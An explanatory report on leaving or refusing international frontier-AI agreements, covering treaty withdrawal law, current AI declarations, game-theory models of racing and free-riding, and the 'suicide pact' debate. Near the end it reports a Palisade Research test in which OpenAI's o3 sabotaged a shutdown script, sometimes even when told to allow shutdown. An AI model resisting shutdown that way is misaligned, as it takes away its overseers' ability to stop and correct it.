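# Leaving or refusing international AI agreements: what states gain, what they risk, and what nuclear and climate treaties show

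## Which international AI agreements exist, and what does it mean to leave or never join one?

States sometimes agree to limit a technology that all of them could use. These restraint agreements limit what a state may build, test, deploy or emit, and they cover nuclear and biological weapons, missile defences, greenhouse gases and ozone-destroying chemicals. A state that ratifies or accedes to such a treaty becomes a party and is legally bound by it. All other states are non-parties, whether they refused to sign, signed but never ratified, or left.

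Researchers and some governments want a restraint agreement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A common proposal is a compute cap, a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. No restraint agreement exists as of early December 2026. Governments have issued many declarations about AI, written a treaty on AI and human rights, and set up a new line of communication between Washington and Beijing, but none of these restricts how capable a system a state or its companies may build.

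### Ways of being outside

A state can stay out of an agreement by never signing it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so they took on none of its duties.

A state that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, but the treaty does not bind the state until it ratifies. The executive usually signs, and many constitutions require the legislature to approve ratification. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected ratification in 1999, which left the country a signatory but not a party.

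A party can withdraw from an agreement, normally by giving advance notice and staying bound until the notice period ends. The United States did this in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that restricted missile defences. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993, took it back before the period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Both cases appear in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys how arms and environmental treaties end and what an AI agreement might copy from them.

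Suspending a treaty is less clear legally than withdrawing from one. In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, alleging that the United States was not complying. New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and the United States called the step legally invalid. The treaty formally stayed in force, but on-site inspections, which the two sides had paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic, never resumed.

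New START then expired in February 2026. Letting a treaty expire without agreeing on a successor is the quietest way to leave it, because no government has to give notice or reasons.

Finally, a state can stay in an agreement and cheat. As president of Russia, Boris Yeltsin admitted to violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, which Moscow had never left. States can also neglect their obligations openly, which is milder than cheating. New national emissions plans under the Paris Agreement on climate change were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by that September, according to figures that Finke cites.

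For the states that remain, these routes differ mostly in how much warning they give. When a state formally withdraws, the others learn that its restraint is about to end, and roughly when. A state that cheats gives no warning and still takes part as a member. A count of formal withdrawals will therefore understate how often restraint fails, and it will also miss the states that never joined.

### What the law requires

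The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law that binds all states. Four of the convention's articles matter here.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state can end this obligation by letter. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court under President Clinton, but in 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the country would not become a party. It said the United States had no legal obligations arising from the signature.

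Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In those cases, the state must give twelve months' notice. For example, when North Korea tried in 1997 to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, the UN's position was that it could not leave without every other party's agreement.

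Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because circumstances have changed, but only if the change was fundamental and unforeseen. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this rule to leave a treaty on building dams along the Danube.

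Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet Article 62's test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties had. This looks doubtful, because negotiators of a compute cap would worry first about an outside rival overtaking them, so it would be hard to call that unforeseen. The parties' obligation to train nothing above the cap would also stay the same, and only the disadvantage of complying would grow. A government that wants the right to leave in that situation should have it written into the treaty.

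Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal through a supreme-interests clause. The wording goes back to the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the ABM Treaty, the NPT, START and New START all have a version of it. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject matter, "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The departing state makes that judgment itself, and no court or council has to agree. It must give the other parties notice and, in most versions, a statement of the events it is citing. Under the NPT, the statement also goes to the UN Security Council.

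Other states can still dispute a withdrawal. Many NPT parties do not recognise North Korea's, and the United States regards the country as a violator rather than a former member.

Arms control treaties have short notice periods for withdrawal. New START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT require three months (Finke gives six for the NPT, but Article X sets three), while START and the ABM Treaty require six. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, requires twelve months, and a state that is at war when the period ends remains bound until the war is over. The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then requires one year's notice, with no reasons needed. By comparison, Finke cites an analysis by Koremenos and Nau of 86 international agreements in which a four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile,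 meaning that roughly seven in ten require at least four months' notice.

The rules for leaving a treaty do not apply to a political declaration. The Vienna Convention covers agreements that governments intend to be binding under international law, and a declaration is deliberately non-binding. A government can therefore drop it without notice, reasons or a vote, and a new government can ignore what the last one endorsed without saying so.

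The practical gap between a treaty and a declaration is smaller than the legal one, though. Finke assumes that even a binding AI treaty could not physically stop a great power from training a model, and that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A declaration relies on reputation too. A treaty adds a clear rule, so that other states can tell when someone has broken it, and a waiting period in which they can respond.

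### What states have signed on AI

One treaty deals with AI in general. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. Its parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it sets no limit on AI training or capability. A party can leave at any time on about three months' notice, without giving reasons. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but signing alone does not make it a party. China took no part in the drafting.

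Nearly every other agreement is a political declaration. The table shows where the two leading states in frontier AI stand on the main declarations.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | declined | endorsed |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | declined | declined |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | endorsed | endorsed |
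| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | not among launch signatories | not among launch signatories |
| Paris call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | not among first signatories | not among first signatories |

In most of the rows, the two powers sign vague texts and avoid specific ones. The 2025 Paris statement is an exception, because it committed its signatories to little more than Bletchley had, yet the United States declined to sign it, as did Britain. The American change of course between Bletchley and Paris also shows how little leaving a declaration involves. A new administration had taken office, and it could put the earlier text aside without following any procedure.

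The military declaration was issued at a summit in Spain on the responsible use of AI in armed forces. About 35 of the 85 states attending backed it, so in this case the great powers were in the majority that did not back it.

The Call for Control comes closest to asking for a restraint agreement. As published by the President of the Republic of Finland in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it carried the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and of the president of the European Commission. Any state may add its name later. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and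 convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This request does not commit states to creating the institution, and a duty to convene would not necessarily require anyone to stop development.

The Paris call of 9 November is more unusual because both states and companies signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the United States did not, so some of the companies that any limit would have to cover have promised more, at least on paper, than the government with power over them.

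Two further efforts have no text yet. One concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In September, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called for states to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument that November, according to the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules but left open whether the rules will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The other effort is a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the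 G20 to seek the compact. It is still a proposal, so no state has had the chance to join or refuse it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

An agreement to restrain frontier AI would achieve little without both the United States and China, so contacts between the two matter more than how many states sign. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House fact sheet released afterwards listed a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though researchers use the word more narrowly for AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The fact sheet left unclear which incidents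 would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

Beijing confirmed the outline. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China's foreign ministry also said the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu judged that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs, and American officials did not claim a breakthrough on AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "no specific new AI developments" and that Trump said he meant to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

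The summit produced a commitment to talk. Neither government accepted inspection or any limit on training, testing or deploying AI, so we can learn little from the channel about what happens when a state defects. A government that stopped responding would lose some goodwill and a source of warning, but it would regain no capability because it had given none up.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement and that AI should not act autonomously in such decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military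 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The two accounts do not contradict each other, but an understanding that only one side describes gives a later government very little to withdraw from. Another meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

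On 29 September, four days after the September summit, Trump and the heads of six large American technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. It is not an international agreement, because no other state signed it, and a company that abandoned it would not be withdrawing from anything in international law. The companies committed to internal monitoring, external audits and board oversight of frontier systems, as Kanchwala described in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, and its supporters instead called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, objects that nothing in it compels the signatories to act and that it does not cover autonomous weapons. The accord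 also did not signal a change of policy abroad. A week earlier, at the UN, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) noted in *Statement*.

### No binding limit to leave

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI, and Finke describes the efforts towards one as still at a very early stage. No state has yet faced the choice of leaving such an agreement, so evidence on how states make that choice, and on what follows, has to come from other treaties.

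Finke draws that evidence from both arms control and environmental agreements, on the grounds that AI partly resembles each. AI may carry a risk of catastrophe for everyone, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and a state that holds back gives up economic benefits, as it does when it burns less fossil fuel. The analogy is weakest on speed. Ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time to sign a convention in 1985 with no binding cuts and add the cuts two years later. By the figures Finke uses, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, only slightly longer than the notice a party must give before leaving the NPT.

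## What does a state gain by staying outside while others hold back?

When other states restrain themselves, a state outside the agreement can gain in three ways. It can free-ride, enjoying the benefits of their restraint, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, without restraining itself. It can gain relative to a rival that is holding back. It may also attract the industry, investment and skilled people that the new rules drive out of the member states.

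These gains often come together, but a remedy for one may leave another in place. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, distinguishes free-riding from "trade leakage". If only some countries cut their emissions, carbon-intensive industry tends to move to the others, whose emissions then rise. A border tax on the carbon emitted in making imports could stop this by removing the foreign producers' cost advantage, but the countries outside would still free-ride on the slower warming that others had paid for. Leakage also weakens the agreement, because some of the activity it restricts continues elsewhere. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions, partly because it worried about leakage.

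Relative gain matters only between rivals. A free-rider loses nothing when an agreement's members prosper, but a state that fears a rival may refuse a deal that would make both richer, if the rival would gain more.

### Barrett's model of who joins

No world government exists to force states to join a treaty or stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore looked for agreements that would hold without outside enforcement. In models of this kind, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the policy that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

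In an invented example, ten identical states can each practise restraint or not. A state that practises restraint loses 2.5, but every state, including that one, gains 1. A state that does so alone has a net loss of 1.5, so without an agreement none do and all get 0.

| States practising restraint | Net payoff to each of them | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
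| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none left |

The stable agreement has three members. If one left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes this as a carrot and a stick, because members do more when a state joins and less when one leaves, although doing less hurts them too.

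A fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 3 outside and would get 1.5 inside. Each of the seven outsiders gets six times as much as each member, but all ten states would get 7.5 each if they all held back. An agreement of all ten would not last either, because any one state could leave and get 9 while the other nine continued to hold back.

The stable agreement would have three members however many states there were, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) note in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, where the cost is also 2.5 times the benefit. Raising the cost of restraint produces a larger but less valuable agreement. At a cost of 8.5, nine of the ten states would join, each netting 0.5, and restraint by all ten would bring only 1.5 each. A large membership can therefore mean that states had little to gain from restraint.

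Barrett's 1994 paper also includes a model in which states interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, as long as they would not later prefer to call the punishment off. Barrett concluded from both models that an agreement improves little on having none when many countries share the resource.

A penalty on outsiders can make joining the better choice. A state that joins loses 2.5 by holding back and gets 1 back from its own restraint, a net loss of 1.5. Suppose the three members impose a penalty of 2 on every state outside. A fourth state then gets 1 if it stays out and 1.5 if it joins, so it joins. Each remaining state also does better by 0.5 if it joins, so all ten end up as members and none is penalised. Any penalty above 1.5 has the same effect.

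Members have to be willing to carry out the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg study tariffs on outsiders, who can retaliate with their own, and they do not consider a promise not to retaliate credible. If retaliation is possible, the threat of tariffs either fails to change states' incentives or makes joining worthwhile only after enough others have joined. A treaty can deal with this tipping point by taking effect only when that many states have ratified it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment, groups that needed a majority to link trade to the public good tried to do so less often than groups in which one player could force the link. But they coordinated more successfully when they tried, and they were better off overall. In lecture slides, Barrett describes the international system as very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination.

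### When states compare themselves with a rival

The states in the example care only about their own payoffs. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, argued in 1988 that real states also watch what their partners gain, because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is the partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap.

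A little of this concern is enough to break up the agreement of three. Suppose one member gets 0.5 while its rival, an outsider, gets 3. The member's utility is then 0.5 − 2.5k. If it leaves, the agreement collapses and both get 0. The member therefore prefers collapse if k is above 0.2, meaning it cares more than a fifth as much about the gap as about its own payoff.

If both rivals belong to an agreement of all ten states, neither has an advantage over the other, but each has more reason to leave than it would without the rivalry. A state that leaves gains 1.5 and opens a gap of 2.5 over its rival, so with k equal to 1, leaving is worth 4 to it instead of 1.5. The penalty needed to keep it in rises only from 1.5 to 2, because a penalty that falls only on the state that leaves also narrows the gap.

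Two papers from 1991 limit this argument. In Robert Powell's model, states care about their own welfare, and a rival's gain matters only if the rival could use it in a war worth fighting. If war would do too much damage to be worthwhile, cooperation becomes possible again. Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when only two states are involved. With many states of similar size, one that falls slightly behind a partner can make up for it by gaining on the others.

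Snidal's result implies poor prospects for an agreement on frontier AI, because two states are far ahead of the rest. Finke uses an estimate that puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Powell's argument gives more reason for hope, but it depends on whether a state could use a lead of a few months to coerce or disarm its rival before the rival caught up. Nobody knows whether it could, and governments may act on the fear that a rival could. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

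### When the forbidden activity is dangerous to the state doing it

A country bears only a small part of the damage from the coal it burns, but losing control of an advanced AI system could destroy that country along with everyone else, so it has a selfish reason for restraint.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when this reason is strong enough. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One country will develop AGI first and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while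 the other accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of developing AGI first.

Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff, before counting the danger. If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off at the baseline. If it is less than c, neither wants to be the only one accelerating, so an agreement to hold back can last. For example, with the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, accelerating alone adds 2, so mutual restraint is stable if the danger lowers each country's expected payoff by more than 2.

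Even then, mutual acceleration is also stable. In this model, the whole cost c falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates, so a country that joins its rival in racing adds no danger and improves its own chance of winning. A state that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, however large c is. This result depends on an assumption that may be wrong, since two reckless programmes could well be more dangerous than one.

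Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, while earning money from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if countries earn more by holding back than by accelerating during this period. That seems unlikely if customers want the newest models, so the danger would have to be greater to outweigh the income lost by holding back.

If the danger is large enough, states mostly need reassurance from each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma and concludes that a treaty between rational states would probably not need strong enforcement. This only follows if both governments believe in the danger. A government that thinks the danger is small still gains by racing, and it will see a treaty as a way to hold its rival back.

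*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to unequal states. A leader and a follower each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Winning after pausing carries no risk of catastrophe, but winning after racing has a 15% chance of causing one, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W is how much a state loses by coming second. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. The states are uncertain what building superintelligence would take, and the more uncertain they are, the less a lead matters.

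The paper's formulas give thresholds for C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low, two equal states will each keep to a mutual pause when C is at least 1.6. One state would pause while the other raced only if C were at least about 8.9.

Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader will pause even alone if C is above about 1.4, but the follower will not match the pause unless C is above about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This is the clearest example of the non-signatory advantage. The advantage shrinks if losing is less bad. For example, if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the follower will match the pause once C is above about 2.2.

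Joining could be better for the follower than the model suggests. In the model, one state still wins even when both pause, and it is probably the leader, so a follower that joins probably still loses, only more slowly. The follower would give up less under an agreement that froze both programmes or shared the benefits. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mainly expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes, none of which shows that a government thinks the danger is above its threshold. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

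### The leader

In Barrett's example, every state's restraint is equally valuable. With frontier AI, one state racing could endanger all the others, however many hold back. A state that can reach the dangerous level therefore cannot race and still enjoy the safety of an agreement. Only states too far behind to cause the catastrophe themselves can free-ride fully.

The United States would gain most from staying outside if China held back anyway. It could extend its lead, sell better models and attract companies from states that had accepted limits. But China would have little reason to hold back if the United States did not, so in practice the United States has to compare an agreement with a race.

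Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple test of that choice, mainly to assess whether two blocs would keep an agreement that they verify through special hardware on AI chips. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning a race is worth U, and losing is worth 0. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q the chance that the first bloc to defect wins. Defecting is worth U(1 − d)q, so the agreement is stable if this is below 1. If U is 1.5 and d is 10%, a bloc would defect only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74%. If U is 2, with the same d, the threshold falls to 56%.

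The same test applies to joining, except that q is now the leader's chance of winning an open race. A leader with an 80% chance and a U of 1.5 would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. If it put the risk lower, the follower could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. The test treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose, so the test probably understates the appeal of racing.

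### The close follower

A follower can catch up with a leader that has stopped, but this can take longer than the size of the lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up, so it needs twelve months to close the gap. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research would need only 4.4 months. The gain from staying outside therefore depends heavily on how much computing power the follower has.

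Gan then lets the follower accept or refuse an agreement to pause. In an illustrative set of payoffs, a pause by both is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, and a race is worth 1. Advancing while the other stays paused is worth 3.2, and waiting while the other advances is worth 0.6. If the follower refuses, the leader does not pause alone, so both race and the follower gets 1. The follower can get 3.2 only by joining and then advancing in secret, which makes cheating more tempting than open refusal for a close follower.

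The agreement can work if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. This becomes harder over time because both countries keep adding chips, which would help a secret programme catch up faster. A programme begun a year into the pause could catch up in 8.6 months, and one begun after two years could do so in 5.7. With the costs Gan chose, the countries would stop accepting the monitoring after about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about month 32.

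These dates illustrate the model and do not forecast how long a treaty would last. Gan takes the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the payoffs without evidence. In the model, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to surpass human scientists in every field. As Gan acknowledges, cheating in this case benefits the follower only if the temporary lead is useful in itself. Powell's argument depends on the same condition.

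### Everyone else

States far behind the frontier can free-ride most easily. If the leading states accept a compute cap, the rest become safer from an AI catastrophe without giving up anything they could have built. Most would close little of the gap with the leaders, because they lack the chips.

A compute cap does make catching up easier in one respect, because the leaders can no longer increase the computing power they use for training. Finke considers an outsider that was well behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap, which would put it on roughly equal terms with the leaders. The leaders could still improve their models through better data and algorithms, which the cap does not limit, but some of those improvements would probably spread to the outsider.

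An outsider's access to chips depends largely on who joins the agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and American companies design many of them. If both cooperated, the parties could refuse to supply outsiders, although they could not easily recover chips already sold. But Taiwan's status is disputed, and China would object to its joining as a state. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges this problem. Without some arrangement for Taiwan, the main source of chips could remain outside the agreement.

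Chip restrictions may do less against a state that already has many chips than against one that has few. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's knowledge adds 2.9 months. Protecting algorithms from theft and leaks could therefore matter more than chip controls against a close follower.

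States outside the agreement might also attract AI companies that want to train above the cap, though nobody can say how many would move until a binding limit exists. Researchers can move quickly, but a company would need chips, electricity and a large data centre in the new country, and would probably want to keep its customers in the states it had left. The most likely hosts are rich states with spare electricity and many chips already installed.

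Leading states could also pay others to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states that are not at the frontier. In the invented example of ten states, paying each state that joins just over 1.5 would work as well as a penalty of that size. If everyone joined, the three original members would gain 7 each, or 21 in total, which would cover the roughly 10.5 needed to pay the other seven. But each of the three would then be tempted to leave and let the other two pay. In an AI agreement, the leading states could offer access to models trained below the cap. These models cost little to copy, but the states receiving them would still need chips to run them.

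## Is an AI treaty a suicide pact, or is refusing one?

Politicians usually discuss treaties in terms of survival rather than payoffs. Opponents of an AI treaty warn that a country that held back its AI development would end up at the mercy of a rival that did not. Supporters warn that the AI race could kill everyone, including the winner. Each side accuses the other of risking national suicide.

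### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "suicide pact" entered American law through a dispute about free speech. In 1946 Arthur Terminiello, a suspended Catholic priest, gave an antisemitic speech in a Chicago hall while a crowd outside threw stones. A court fined him for breach of the peace, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction 5–4 in *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949). Justice Robert Jackson, who had prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, dissented. He thought the disorder resembled the street politics that had helped Hitler to power, and he warned that the Court's logic might "convert the constitutional Bill of Rights into a suicide pact".

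Justice Arthur Goldberg took up the phrase in *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), writing for the majority that the Constitution protects individual rights but "is not a suicide pact". The Court still ruled against the government, holding that Congress could not strip people of citizenship as punishment for going abroad to avoid the draft unless they first had a criminal trial. The authorities lost both cases, so the phrase began as a warning about an extreme that most of the justices did not think they had reached.

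Lawyers later applied the idea to international obligations. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Louis René Beres, an American scholar of international law, has often written that international law is not a suicide pact, usually when defending Israel's right to strike first. Supreme-interests clauses apply the same idea to treaties by letting a state leave to save itself.

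If an AI treaty had such a clause, the argument against joining would have to be that a rival could gain the capability the treaty was meant to prevent before a compliant state noticed, left and caught up. This depends on the rival's breakout time, which is how long it needs to gain that capability after it stops complying. Gan's figure for a secret programme begun a year into a pause was 8.6 months. With a three-month notice period, the leading state could therefore leave the treaty before the rival finished if it discovered the programme within about five and a half months.

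Lumumba Di-Aping, a Sudanese diplomat speaking for the G77 bloc of developing countries, used the phrase at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference to object to an agreement he thought too weak to prevent harm. Jackson had worried about keeping a commitment too strictly. The Copenhagen Accord contained no binding emissions cuts, and Di-Aping said its goal of keeping global warming below 2°C would mean far more warming than that in much of Africa. He said it asked Africa to "sign a suicide pact, an incineration pact" for the sake of a few countries' economic dominance. States without frontier AI could make the same complaint about a treaty that let the leading states keep racing.

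*Can AI's Threat Awaken Humanity in Time?* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive American news site Common Dreams, applies the phrase to the AI race itself. It refers to "the logic of a global suicide pact", in which everyone may see the danger but nobody feels free to drop out.

### The case against restraint

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the suicide-pact argument against an AI treaty without using the phrase. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that a treaty would constrain the United States and leave China free to build. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

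They believe that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that the American legal system would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct during the Cold War. They add that a state that keeps a treaty stops learning about the technology it has given up, so a state that cheats gains knowledge as well as weapons.

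Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants to slow the United States down because China is behind in both models and hardware. This argument is weaker without the first one. If both countries honoured a freeze, the United States would keep its lead. China would gain from an honest slowdown only if it could keep catching up within the rules, for instance by copying American methods. A compute cap would still allow that, but a full halt would mostly prevent it.

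Dodge and Hochberg take their evidence of cheating from other treaties, and some of it is strong. Moscow broke the Biological Weapons Convention, as Yeltsin admitted. But that treaty had no inspection system, so the case mainly shows what can happen when nobody checks. Dodge and Hochberg reply that nobody could check AI either, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

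Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people, and to advance as quickly as possible themselves. They cite estimates that these bottlenecks have a half-life of five to ten years.

This plan protects the United States against Chinese AI but does little about American AI that its makers cannot control, a danger Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe. They report a test in which Palisade Research tried to shut down several AI models. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. These contrived tests of a 2025 model cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is. According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing both this material and most of the claims about inspection,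 and Dodge and Hochberg then edited it.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, makes a similar case but accepts that AI carries immense risks. It denies that a pause would reduce them. It argues that American power and security guarantees have done more than the NPT to hold back nuclear weapons, and that Washington cannot offer equivalent guarantees for AI. It adds that because hackers already use AI, no sane leader would give up advanced defences and trust others to punish an attacker.

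The essay ends with the claim that "Unilateral disarmament does not work". This objection applies to a bill it criticizes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, but not to its other target, a treaty negotiated with China. A treaty that stopped only the training of more capable models would also let each country keep the defensive tools it already had, although new kinds of attack might gradually make them less useful.

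Some people who build frontier AI share the worry about a rival. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a critical response by Lifland (2026), quotes the passage. Amodei also wrote that he believed AI could be safe and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His argument therefore depends on how large the danger is, which Dodge and Hochberg do not estimate.

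### A race that nobody survives

Since 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has called the AI competition a "suicide race" instead of an arms race, because nobody wins if a competitor loses control of a superintelligent system. Sanders (2026) makes the same point in *Pause AI Development NOW*, calling such a system "humanity's problem" rather than an American or Chinese one.

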